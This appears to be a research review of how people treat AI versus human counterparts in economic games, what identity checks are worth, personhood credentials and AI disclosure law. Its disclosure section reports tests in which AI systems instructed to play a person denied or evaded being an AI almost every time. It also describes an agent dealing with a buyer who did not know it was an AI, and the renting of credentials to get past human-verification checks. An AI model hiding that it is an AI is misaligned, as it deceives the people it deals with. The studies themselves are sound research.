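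In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and seldom the joint one. They seem to have cooperated with a near-copy because they expected it to match their choice, not out of loyalty to their own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger that was likely to match their choices as with a copy that was equally likely to do so.

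A copy may also be a better partner because of how it acts. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), pairs of models that represented text more similarly earned more in a public goods game. Estimated earnings were 30% to 35% higher with complete similarity than with none.

Stronger models may respond more to similarity. Kundu and colleagues used smaller versions of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, partly to limit costs. They cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models were more favourable to treating their own choice as evidence about another's. But that result concerns the models' attitudes, and a model that favours this reasoning may not act on it in a game.

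### Sensitivity to wording

The effect of telling a model who it is playing can depend heavily on its other instructions. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round public goods game. Each model received 10 points per round, and every point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The instructions described the opponent either as another AI agent or, falsely, as the same model.

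The researchers ran 100 games for each combination of instructions, then repeated the experiment with new wording. The table shows how many more or fewer points a model contributed per round when it "knew" that it was playing itself:

| Model | Both told to favour the group: first wording | New wording | Both told to favour themselves: first wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
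| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

Under the first wording, naming the model made group-minded players less generous and selfish players more generous. Under the second wording, most of these effects nearly disappeared or reversed. When the instructions favoured neither the group nor the player, naming the model changed average contributions by about half a point or less under both wordings.

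Besides changing the wording in the second version, Long and Teplica stopped asking for reasoning and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name before each round. The repetition may have mattered, because Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated it in its reasoning as a hint to reconsider its strategy. In a third experiment, four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played together with instructions to favour the group. Naming the model raised contributions by up to 2.5 points, whereas it had lowered them with two players.

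Newer models are sensitive to irrelevant details too. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, some cooperated less when the instructions called the same comparison a measure of difference instead of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the supposed similarity score came from random coin tosses. To learn whether its AI agent treats people differently from other AIs, a company would therefore have to vary the counterpart's label in a real social dilemma and repeat the test with several wordings.

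## When it is worth paying to find out who the other party is

In nearly all the experiments so far, people either learned for free whether their counterpart was an AI or had no way to find out. In ordinary life, they can often find out by spending some time or money, as the Toronto buyer could have done with a phone call. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how likely the counterpart is to be an AI and on what the person would do differently if they knew.

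### What a perfect check is worth

Suppose a person must choose whether to cooperate or defect, and a share *p* of possible counterparts are AIs. Cooperating with a human leaves the person better off than defecting by g_H, and defecting against an AI leaves them better off than cooperating by g_A. Both amounts can include guilt and fairness as well as money, so g_A may be positive because the person expects an AI to defect or because they feel free to exploit it.

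Without a check, the person has to treat everyone alike. Cooperating with everyone costs g_A whenever the counterpart turns out to be an AI, an average loss of p × g_A. Defecting against everyone costs g_H whenever the counterpart turns out to be human, an average loss of (1 − p) × g_H. The person does best to accept the smaller loss, and a perfect check avoids it:

value of a perfect check = min{p × g_A, (1 − p) × g_H}.

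With g_H = 4 and g_A = 2, for example, cooperating with everyone is the better policy until AIs make up two thirds of counterparts. The table shows what a check is worth and how often the person cooperates if it costs 0.5:

| Share of AIs | Best choice without a check | Value of a check | Buy it for 0.5? | Cooperation if nobody can check | Cooperation if people can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
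| 10% | Cooperate | 0.2 | No | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | Cooperate | 1.0 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | Defect | 0.8 | Yes | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | Defect | 0.2 | No | 0% | 0% |

At this price, a check is worth buying only when between 25% and 87.5% of counterparts are AIs. Its value peaks at 1.33 when two thirds are AIs, because that is when a person is most unsure what to do. Uncertainty about who the counterpart is peaks earlier, at 50%.

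Cheap checks can therefore lower or raise cooperation. When there is a 50% chance that the counterpart is an AI, people who check stop cooperating with AIs. When the chance is 80%, checking leads them to cooperate with humans they would otherwise have treated as probable AIs.

The value of a check depends on the true share of AIs, but people can only act on their guess. Someone who thinks that 10% of counterparts are AIs will turn down a check that costs 0.5, even if the true share is 50% and the check is worth 1. The Toronto buyer, who never doubted that he was talking to a man, would presumably have paid nothing. People can also mistake a human opponent for an AI, as many participants did in Ferraz and Houf's auction.

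When two parties deal repeatedly, one check can serve for every later round. At a share of 10%, a check that costs 0.5 and is worth 0.2 a round would pay for itself by the third round. This estimate somewhat overstates the check's value, because a person who waits sees how the counterpart behaves and may have less need to know whether it is human or AI.

### When the answer would change nothing

A check is worth nothing to someone who would make the same choice either way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Anwar and Georgalos, people who could chat before every round cooperated 85% of the time with an AI and 76% with a person. If the two groups were alike, people would have cooperated with either kind of partner in at least 61% of choices, so most would have had little use for a check. By contrast, 75% of American second players in the 2021 trust game repaid a person and 34% repaid an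 AI, so at least 41% of them would have treated the two differently.

The value of knowing also depends on the choices available. In Jiang and colleagues' trust game, selectors who invested 10 points got back an average of 19.1 from a bot and 11.4 from a person. Investing in either kind is profitable on average, so a selector who has only one candidate and cares only about money should pay nothing to find out which kind it is. If a selector has one candidate of each kind but can't tell them apart, picking at random returns 15.25 points on average. Knowing which is the bot would raise this to 19.1, so a check is worth up to 3.85 points.

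The value of a check to its buyer can differ greatly from its value to both parties together. In the earlier example, bots return 5 points and people return 11, so a selector without labels keeps the money. If half of all candidates are bots, a check lets the selector invest only in the humans and gain 1 point from each, or an average of 0.5 points per check. But each investment creates 20 points, so the check adds an average of 10 points in total, and 9.5 of them go to the human candidates. A check that costs 1 point would therefore leave the pair better off overall, but no selector would buy it. The human candidates have a much stronger reason to offer proof of identity.

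A check can also be worth paying for when it doesn't increase the players' combined earnings. In the three-player bargaining game of Godazgar and colleagues, players with one opponent labelled AI gained about 8 pence a round, almost entirely at that opponent's expense, so it might have made sense for them to pay a few pence for the labels.

### Checks that make mistakes

Most real checks are imperfect. Let *s* be the hit rate, the share of AIs that a detector correctly flags, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of humans that it wrongly flags. Someone who acts on the result will sometimes defect against a human and sometimes cooperate with an AI, so the value falls to

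min{p × g_A, (1 − p) × g_H} − (1 − p) × f × g_H − p × (1 − s) × g_A.

With the same payoffs and half of counterparts AIs, a detector that catches 80% of AIs and wrongly flags 10% of humans is worth 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect detector. Defecting against wrongly flagged humans accounts for 0.2 of the loss, and missing AIs accounts for the other 0.2. If the formula gives a negative number, the person does better to ignore the detector, so it is worth nothing.

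If only 10% of counterparts are AIs, the detector flags 8 AIs and 9 humans for every 100 counterparts checked. A flagged counterpart is then more likely to be human than AI, and acting on the flag loses 0.2 on average. Even if it were free, the detector would help only when between 20% and 90% of counterparts were AIs. At a price of 0.5, that range shrinks to between 45% and 77.5%.

A perfect check is worth most at the share of AIs where both possible mistakes cause the same average loss. At that share, an imperfect check is worth (s − f) times as much as a perfect one, so the detector in the example is worth 70% as much. A detector that flags humans as often as AIs is worth nothing, however many AIs it catches.

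### Telling from conversation alone

The easiest check is to talk to the counterpart and form an opinion. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They had 786 people chat by text in groups of three while working on a creative, ethical or analytical task. Some groups included one or two undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, participants judged each teammate to be human or AI, or said they were not sure.

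The judges called 31.7% of the AIs "AI", but also 27.6% of the humans. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") summarises the difference. It assumes that a judge's suspicion varies from one teammate to the next, and measures how many standard deviations higher the average suspicion is for AIs than for humans. A d′ of 0 means that judges cannot tell the two apart, and the detector in the earlier example would have a d′ of about 2.1. The 1,572 judgements gave a d′ of 0.117, with an uncertainty range from −0.007 to 0.257. A judge with a d′ of 0.117 who had to pick the AI from a pair of one human and one AI would be right about 53% of the time.

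With the payoffs used above, such judgements would help only if between about 64% and 68% of counterparts were AIs. Even then they would be worth at most 0.05, compared with 1.33 for a perfect check. Outside that range, people would do better to ignore their impressions and treat every counterpart the same way.

The conversations contained useful clues, but people misread them. A more conversational style was one of the strongest signs of an AI, yet it made participants less likely to suspect a teammate. Participants were also more suspicious of quick replies, though speed did not reliably separate AIs from humans in groups with one AI and two humans. A statistical classifier that used the wording and timing of messages picked out the AI in 95.3% of those groups.

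Yan and colleagues trained the classifier on other conversations involving the same AI agents, which gave it an advantage. A newer model or one with different instructions might be harder to detect. But the result shows that a good tool could be worth paying for even when a person's own impression has almost no value.

People might also do better if they knew to look. These participants had no warning that a teammate might be an AI, and they were busy with a task instead of asking probing questions. The researchers conclude that poor detection was widespread, with no skilled minority. But each participant judged only two teammates, far too few to identify who is skilled.

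Participants were better at noticing how the AIs behaved. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in supportive agents at 5.57 on average and in contrarian agents at 4.87. The gap between humans, at 5.47, and AIs, at 5.22, was smaller. People may therefore learn something useful about how a counterpart behaves from a conversation, even when it doesn't help them work out whether the counterpart is human or AI.

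### Paying for help that does not help

People who cannot tell whether the other party is an AI might buy a detector, but they could easily pay too much. Fu and Hanaki (2025), in *Paying AI to Detect AI*, had 158 students in Japan read 22 news articles and estimate how much of each an AI had written. Students gave an estimate after 30 seconds, then had two more minutes to reread and revise. Before each half of the experiment, they bid up to 500 yen a round for help with the revision. Some groups were offered a detector based on GPT-4o, and others a chat with another student.

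The computer then drew a random price in each round. Students who had bid at least that much got help at that price, though occasionally someone was left out to make the numbers even. Because their bids didn't affect the price, students had a reason to bid what they thought the help was worth.

Students' opening bids averaged 202 and 207 yen in the two groups offered the detector, and 87 and 110 yen in the two offered help from a fellow student. But getting help changed accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points (standard error 0.9), and the detector helped no more than a fellow student did. When GPT-4o had written the AI passages, students would have scored better by answering "50%" every time.

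Fu and Hanaki estimate that the average buyer was 226 to 280 yen worse off with the detector and 112 to 145 yen worse off with help from a fellow student. These figures overstate the losses because they are based on students' full bids, and the random price students paid was about half their bid on average. Still, help that doesn't improve accuracy isn't worth paying for at any price.

The problem persisted even after students saw, halfway through, how accurate they had been with and without help. Those who could buy the detector were more likely to raise their bids than those who could buy a chat. Bids also did not clearly rise when the articles were harder to judge.

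These students were checking news articles, not deciding how to treat a counterpart, so the amounts are weak evidence of what people would pay for an identity check. But people buying identity checks could easily make the same mistake, because they usually don't know a detector's hit rate or false-alarm rate. Fu and Hanaki want regulators to make developers publish such figures. Even then, buyers would need some idea of how common AIs are among their counterparts.

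### Why free riders return when checking lapses

The calculations so far take the mix of counterparts as given. But if some counterparts benefit from going unnoticed, the mix may depend on how carefully people check.

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, modelled this problem with honest and dishonest people who meet in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Involuntary signs of emotion, such as a blush, give an imperfect clue to who is honest. According to Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, cooperators in this model have to pay to recognise one another.

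A simplified version shows why the cost matters. Suppose that scrutiny is perfect and lets a cooperator find another cooperator. In Anwar and Georgalos's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 30 points and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector takes 37 and the other gets nothing. If a share *d* of the population defects, a cooperator can expect:

without scrutiny: 30 × (1 − d);

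with scrutiny at cost c: 30 − c.

Checking is worthwhile when *d*, the share of defectors in the population, is above *c*/30, where *c* is the cost of checking in points. If checking costs 3 points, cooperators stop doing it once defectors fall below 10% of the population. Defectors then earn more than cooperators, and their numbers grow. Above 10%, cooperators check, deal only with one another and earn 27, while defectors are left with each other and earn 17. The population therefore hovers around 10% defectors, and checking never eliminates them. Doubling the cost doubles that share, and if checking costs more than 13 points, cooperators earn less than defectors even when they check.

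Defectors can return suddenly. *Simulations of assortative matching* (Sobkowicz, 2018) simulated 1,000 agents that could refuse partners they took for defectors. Agents could pay to recognise others more accurately, and defectors could pay to disguise themselves. Spotting 80% of perfectly disguised defectors cost four times a basic rate, and spotting 90% cost nine times as much as the basic rate.

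In one run, cooperators came to dominate and then competed with each other by putting less effort into recognising defectors, which seemed unnecessary when nearly everyone cooperated. Well-disguised defectors invaded several times, and the cooperators who could still recognise them drove them back. But one invasion came when hardly any cooperators could still recognise a defector. The defectors took over within 14 rounds of the simulation, and cooperation did not recover. In a run where the basic rate was 0.2 instead of 0.3, the population stayed fairly stable.

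The main objection to Frank's model is that it omits defectors who show the outward signs of honesty. Koliofotis points out that such defectors would drive out cooperation if the model included them. He defends the underlying idea by arguing that an emotion can cause both the honest behaviour and the visible sign, so a person cannot easily have one without the other.

Even genuine clues may not protect cooperators. *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) reports that people predicted others' choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance, but that players who cooperated when they expected cooperation still earned less than selfish players. The formula for an imperfect check predicts this result when clues are weak and mistakes are costly.

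None of this work is about telling humans from AIs, so applying it to that problem is an inference. Koliofotis's defence seems unlikely to help, because an AI can produce a friendly, conversational style without the feelings behind it in a person. More basically, dishonest people are bad partners by definition, while AIs may be better partners than humans, as they were in Jiang and colleagues' trust game. A lapse in checking should attract more AIs only where they treat people worse than humans do and their owners gain by hiding them.

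### Trust as checking less often

People who deal with the same partner repeatedly can check often at first and less often later. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, treat this reduction in checking as a form of trust. Their simulated players choose among five strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and have to pay each time they check whether the partner really cooperated:

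- One strategy always cooperates and another always defects, so neither pays for checks.
- Tit-for-tat has to pay for a check in every round.
- Trusting cooperators begin with tit-for-tat. Once the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, they keep cooperating and check only occasionally. If they catch a defection, they go back to tit-for-tat for good.
- Trust exploiters also begin by cooperating, but defect from then on once they have earned the partner's trust.

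The strategies that earn more gradually spread, because players copy those who do better than they do. The next table applies the researchers' formulas to a game of 50 rounds, in which cooperating costs 1 point and gives the partner 2:

| Chance of a check in each round after trust is reached | Average number of checks with a steady cooperator | Average number of rounds in which an exploiter gets away with defecting |
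|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1 |
| 25% | 15 | 4 |
| 4% | 5 | 21 |

If each check deducts 0.25 points from a player's score, two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.75 points a round, while two trusting cooperators who check a quarter of the time after the third round each earn about 0.93.

With that checking rate, trusting cooperation was the most common strategy in the simulations when a check cost up to about 0.3 points. Tit-for-tat became much rarer as the cost rose, and constant defection took over when checks were expensive. At the same checking rate, allowing players to trust raised cooperation at every cost Han and colleagues tried. But when trusting players seldom checked and checks cost little, allowing trust lowered cooperation because exploiters did well.

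The winning strategy also depended on the stakes. In games of about 20 rounds, constant defection won when the stakes were very low, because checks cost too much compared with what cooperation could earn. When the stakes were a thousand times the normal level, exploiters won because a single betrayal earned so much. In longer games, trust worked over a wider range of stakes.

The result for high stakes depends on the unrealistic assumption that players check just as rarely when a thousand times as much is at risk. The value of a check rises in proportion to the stakes, and a person buying a house through an agent would probably check more carefully than one buying a keyboard.

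*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, also called Chicken. Trusting cooperators were common in all three games, but trust raised cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high. In the stag hunt, players who always cooperated could do well without checking anyone.

When players sometimes defected by accident, however, trust raised cooperation even in the stag hunt. One mistake between two tit-for-tat players can start a long exchange of retaliation, whereas a trusting player often doesn't notice the mistake and keeps cooperating. Reducing later checks from 25% of rounds to 4% raised cooperation further in the stag hunt and snowdrift games but lowered it in the prisoner's dilemma. More information about a partner can therefore be harmful when people overreact to it, even if it costs nothing.

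In these models, players pay to learn what a partner did, which can change from round to round. Whether a partner is human usually stays the same, which suggests that one identity check at the start might be enough. But some partners can hand over to an AI partway through, as Robb did when he left his keyboard listing to Muse. In that case, a person might have reason to check again just before sending money or setting out to meet someone.

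### An experiment that would put a price on identity

A limited search of the web and of preprints found no experiment in which participants could pay to learn whether their counterpart was human or AI. The closest experiments sold other things, such as advice. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) reports that players in one-shot social dilemmas would pay more for advice from a human than from an AI, but the players already knew where the advice came from.

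People's stated views of AI are a poor guide to what they would pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 people assessed the opening of a short story labelled as written by a human or an AI. Readers rated the story significantly lower when it was labelled as AI, but they were willing to pay about as much and do about as much work to read the rest. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

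An experiment on identity could combine Jiang and colleagues' trust game with the bidding in *Paying AI to Detect AI*, without deceiving participants. In each round, a selector would have two candidates and be told the true share of bots among all candidates. The selector would bid to learn both identities, and the computer would draw a random price. Among selectors who bid the same amount, the random price would determine who learned the identities, so researchers could measure how the information affected their choices and earnings.

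The selector would first state whom they would choose with and without knowing which candidates were human and which were AI, and how much they expected each kind to return. Researchers could use these answers to calculate how much the information should be worth to that person and compare it with the bid. Someone who would choose the same way regardless should bid nothing, so a positive bid from them would show curiosity or confusion. To tell these apart, the researchers could also sell a useless fact, such as whether a candidate's number was odd or even.

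If bots and people returned the same amounts as before, and selectors knew this, selectors should bid about 1.9 points when half of the candidates are bots and about 1.2 points when 20% or 80% are. The researchers would have to remove the written messages or make them equally long, because selectors could otherwise identify the bots by their longer messages without bidding.

The most revealing variation would let selectors pay the same price to learn either whether a candidate was human or what that candidate had returned in earlier rounds. Perret and colleagues propose games in which people pay to see a partner's action, and they describe a trust-game experiment in which people looked less often once looking cost them money. If selectors mostly bought the record of returns, that would support the view that conduct matters more than whether a candidate is human. If they chose to learn whether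 the candidate was human even when the record predicted returns better, they would be paying for something other than a better choice of partner.

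## Who pays to prove an identity, and who gains by hiding it

The person who wants to know a counterpart's identity pays for the check, but the counterpart sometimes has more to gain from the answer, as the human candidates did in the trust game example with stingy bots. Those candidates could offer proof that they are human. Whether they would do so depends on what selectors conclude about a candidate who offers none.

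### When silence counts as evidence

Suppose that proof of being human is free and no AI can fake it. If people treat humans better than AIs, every human has a reason to supply proof, so anyone who stays silent must be an AI. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made the general argument in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods. Sellers of the best goods reveal their quality, so buyers expect less from those who stay silent. Sellers of the next best goods then reveal theirs, and this continues until buyers can conclude that any seller who stays silent has the worst goods.

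Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed soon afterwards that the cost of proof can stop this process. Some sellers of fairly good products stay silent because better terms would not cover that cost, so buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller has the worst product.

A small model applies this to humans and AIs. Let *G* be how much more a party receives when others are sure it is human than when they are sure it is an AI. A share *q* of parties are human. Only humans can prove what they are, and doing so costs *k*. Others treat a party that offers no proof better in proportion to the chance that it is human.

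If nobody supplies proof, every party receives *q* × *G* on top of what a known AI would get. A human who breaks ranks and supplies proof receives *G* − *k*. Nobody wants to do so when

k ≥ (1 − q) × G.

If all humans supply proof, a silent party is certainly an AI and receives nothing extra. Humans then keep supplying proof as long as

k ≤ G.

Both conditions can hold at once. With *G* = 10, *k* = 5 and 80% humans, each human gets 8 if nobody supplies proof and 5 if everyone does. Each would gain 3 if everyone stopped supplying proof, but if only one human stopped, that human's payoff would fall from 5 to 0.

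| Share of humans | Each human's gain if nobody supplies proof | Each human's gain if all do | Stable outcomes | Share of humans who must supply proof before the rest follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 5 | Both | 89% |
| 80% | 8 | 5 | Both | 75% |
| 60% | 6 | 5 | Both | 33% |
| 40% | 4 | 5 | Only universal proof | None |

An increase in AIs can therefore force humans to pay for proof. Once humans make up less than half of the population, each of them gains by paying, whatever the others do. When humans make up 40%, they are 1 point better off if they all pay than if none do, but still worse off than when AIs were rare and nobody asked for proof.

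The owners of hidden AIs, by contrast, benefit from anything that keeps proof expensive or rare. When 80% of parties are human, a hidden AI gains 8 if nobody supplies proof and nothing if all humans do.

The assumption of proportional treatment suits bargaining, where people can adjust their offers by degrees. Someone who must either cooperate or defect will treat all silent parties alike. Humans would then have no reason to pay for proof until AIs became common enough to change that choice, and then nearly all humans might need it at once. The model also omits the value of proof to the people who receive it.

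*G* can be negative. In Jiang and colleagues' trust game, selectors came to prefer labelled bots, so a bot's owner would have wanted to prove it was a bot, and human candidates would have gained by staying unidentified.

### Credentials for people

One way to lower *k* is to let people prove once that they are human and reuse the proof. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, designed something close to this for online communities, where a person who had behaved badly could return under a new name. They proposed that a trusted intermediary give each person a single identifier per community, without learning which identifier belongs to whom. They explain the method with an envelope:

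1. A person writes the new identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside.
2. The intermediary checks the signature, makes sure that this person has not had an identifier before, and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter.
3. The person takes out the letter and shows it to the community.

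In practice, encryption replaces the envelope. The intermediary could still guess who owns an identifier by noting who applied just before it first appeared, so Friedman and Resnick advise people to wait a random amount of time before using it.

Personhood credentials apply the same idea to telling people from AIs. Adler and colleagues, from universities and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed them in August 2024. According to Freethink, people would enrol in person or through an existing relationship with a government, for example by showing a passport or having an iris scanned. The issuer would then add one public key for that person to a list. When the person used the credential, their device would prove that it holds the private key matching one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. People would have to renew the credential every few years.

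Proving an identity mostly takes one errand, and a person can spread its cost over hundreds of dealings. But when proof costs less, failing to supply it looks more suspicious. If proof costs 0.5 per dealing instead of 5, nobody supplying it is a stable outcome only while AIs make up 5% of parties or less. A low-cost credential could therefore make proof nearly compulsory, even while sparing people most of the expense.

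That is hard on people who cannot get a credential. Suppose that 40% of parties are human and 95% of those humans have credentials. Only about 3% of the parties without a credential are then human, so a person without one gains 0.3 from the chance of being human, compared with 4 if nobody had credentials. Freethink mentions people who lack the time to enrol, have difficulty leaving home or don't trust the issuer. If a repressive government were the only issuer, it could also refuse credentials to its critics.

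To address the last problem, Adler and colleagues propose having several competing issuers. But one person could then collect several credentials and sell the spares. A shared database of everyone's identity would prevent this but reduce privacy. They recommend a compromise in which each person may hold a limited number of credentials, and issuers tell one another only how many a person has.

The cryptography can stop a website from learning who holds a credential, but it only partly resolves the privacy objection, because people still have to trust the issuer with whatever they show at enrolment. World ID, which Freethink calls the first mass personhood credential, scans people's irises and had signed up more than 6 million users by 2024. That year, privacy concerns led authorities in several countries, including Kenya and Spain, to order the company behind it to stop operating.

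Even a perfect credential proves only that a person enrolled, not that the person is writing the messages. Matt Robb could have attached one to his Marketplace account and then let Muse run the account. The Toronto buyer would have seen a verified human while an AI sent him the address. A credential is better suited to limiting how many accounts one operator can run than to establishing who is typing.

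### Rented credentials

An operator may not need to forge a credential if real people will lend theirs. In the model, a credential separates humans from AIs only if getting one costs a human less than *G* and costs an AI's owner, through fraud or rental, more than *G*. If the second condition fails, AIs get credentials too, and people learn little from seeing one.

*The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) describes Idena, a network that admits people who solve puzzles at a fixed time, so that nobody can take part twice. By 2022, an operator could get a validated account for about $20 a month, and a small number of operators controlled around 40% of the network. If an AI used one account for 200 deals a month, the account would cost 10 cents a deal. For comparison, a human label was worth about 15 pence a round in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game. People would probably charge more to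 lend a credential that they also needed for their bank or their job, but the poorest holders would be the most tempted to lend it.

Porobov proposes measuring how much it costs to get a false identity past a given test. Anyone who passes the test could destroy their account in exchange for money. The organiser would start with a small sum and raise it slowly. A sudden wave of people cashing in would show that the sum had passed the cost of making accounts in bulk.

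The cost of forging each account depends on how many the forger makes. Suppose a forger spends $10,000 on equipment and $5 on each account. To break even, the forger must earn $15 per account with 1,000 accounts, but only $6 with 10,000. The organiser therefore has to vary the total money on offer as well as the sum per account, because a small total would not attract a forger with high fixed costs.

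One objection is that putting a price on identities helps the rich buy them. Porobov replies that every test already has a price, and that publishing it helps defenders, who currently have to guess. This reply is reasonable, but Porobov is promoting a protocol he designed. He also suggests that forging three independent verifications costs roughly the sum of forging each one. This does not follow when verifications are rented, because someone who has passed all three can rent them out together for whatever price they will accept.

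### Dues and entry fees for new names

Another approach is to charge every newcomer, human or AI. Friedman and Resnick studied a large population whose members meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see how a player has acted under their current name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

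If people trust newcomers, a player can betray someone, change names and start again with a clean record. People can prevent this by treating newcomers badly for a while, so that a good record is worth keeping. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. On eBay, for example, new sellers may have to accept lower prices.

These dues waste value. If a share *a* of players leaves in each round and new ones replace them, the fraction of the possible payoff that the group loses is

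a / (2 − a).

That is about 5% when a tenth of players leave each round and 11% when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. The model assumes human players, but if it carries over to AI agents, large numbers of agents that exist for only one task would raise turnover and increase the losses from distrusting newcomers.

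A community could charge an entry fee instead. If everyone can afford it, the fee wastes nothing, because it only transfers money and involves no betrayal. But Friedman and Resnick show that it fails when some players are much richer than others. In their example, players stay for ten rounds on average, so membership is worth at most about 10 points. A poor player values each unit of money at one point and won't pay more than 10. A rich player values each unit at a hundredth of a point, so a fee of 10 is worth only 0.1 points to them, much less than the extra point they earn by betraying someone. Only a fee above 100 would stop them, and it would keep every poor player out.

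A fee for newcomers makes it expensive for both humans and AIs to abandon a bad record, but it does not show which of the two a newcomer is. An operator with 10,000 accounts also pays 10,000 times as much as a person with one. If how a party behaves matters more than whether it is human, a fee may be what a marketplace needs, though the problem with rich players applies especially to companies.

### Getting AIs to answer truthfully

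The remaining approach makes AIs and their makers responsible for identification, so people may not need to prove they are human. In the earlier case, 40% of parties are human and proof costs 5. If no AI identifies itself, a silent party gains 4, and humans do better by paying for proof. If a third of AIs identify themselves, humans make up half of the silent parties, a silent party gains 5, and humans no longer gain by paying. If nine in ten AIs identify themselves, a silent party gains 8.7.

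But the AIs that stay hidden also receive 8.7. Each honest operator raises the reward for the dishonest ones, so voluntary honesty is probably fragile.

In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose as a minimum standard that an AI should say it is an AI whenever a user directly asks, even while playing a character. People who enjoy talking to a fictional character could continue without reminders, and anyone in doubt could find out by asking. A company that built this into the model itself would protect people even on the phone, where there is no screen to show a label.

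The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six systems by text: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 Next 80B and Hume's EVI, which is mainly a voice system. They asked each system 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions, and repeated every combination ten times.

| Instructions to the system | How often it disclosed that it was an AI, by text |
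|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost 100% for most systems, but much less for Hume's EVI |
| Play a named person, such as a 20-year-old called Jane | Under 50% for most systems |
| Play that person and never break character | Lower still |
| Play that person and never admit to being an AI | Below 1.5% for every system |

Longer descriptions of the character generally lowered disclosure further, even when they included nothing about how to answer questions about identity. When the researchers added the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked" for GPT-4o and EVI but kept the instruction to hide, disclosure stayed below 25% and was often zero. GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice conversations than by text, while EVI showed no consistent difference.

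These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Each test was a single question in English, and the researchers counted evasive answers as failures to disclose, so a failure did not always mean that the model claimed to be human. The disclosure rate still determines how much someone can learn by asking. Suppose that half of all counterparts are AIs and that humans never claim to be AIs. If 99% of AIs disclose when asked, a counterpart that doesn't disclose has about a 1% chance of being an AI. If half disclose, the chance is 33%. If 1.5% do, it is 49.6%, almost the same as the 50% chance before asking.

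The operators who gain the most by hiding that a model is an AI are also the most likely to instruct it not to disclose this. Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to be honest about being an AI even when later instructions tell them not to be, and filtering their answers to questions about identity. Developers could do this once for all their customers, at little cost per conversation. These measures would not stop an operator from retraining a downloadable model to lie, and they would not have helped the Toronto buyer, who never thought to ask.

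### Who carries the legal duty

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people dealing directly with an AI system be told it is an AI from the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Businesses that only use an AI system have other duties, such as labelling deepfakes.

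Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The duty to tell people about an AI still took effect on schedule. The only grace period in Article 50 covered machine-readable marks on content from systems already on the market, and it ended on 2 December 2026.

Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July set a more demanding standard for AI agents that negotiate, buy or handle correspondence. Providers must design these agents to disclose that they are AIs and whom they are acting for. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will meet people, the agent must identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a summary by Slovenia's communications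 regulator, AKOS, lists vague notices such as "I am a digital assistant" as inadequate, along with any that appear only in the terms of use. An AI must also answer clearly when a user asks whether it is one, which most of the systems in the role-play tests often failed to do.

If Robb had sold his keyboard in the EU, he would probably have counted as a private user with no duties under the Act, but Meta would still have had to make Muse tell the buyer that it was an AI acting for Robb. Meta would have paid for the notice, while Robb would have lost money if buyers who dislike dealing with an AI had made lower offers. Users may therefore prefer agents that identify themselves as quietly as the law allows, and providers that compete for those users have a reason to supply such agents.

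California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, in force since July 2019, puts the duty on the user instead. As enacted, it bars people from using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Users who disclose the bot are not liable. The law targets the party that gains from the deception, but enforcers must pursue many separate users and show what they intended. The European rule can change an agent's behaviour everywhere through one company.

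The European rule doesn't cover replies that an AI drafts and a person properly reviews and sends, so a company can avoid disclosure by paying staff to approve messages. The European Commission tries to limit this by requiring that a person actually review the reply, not just have the option to step in.

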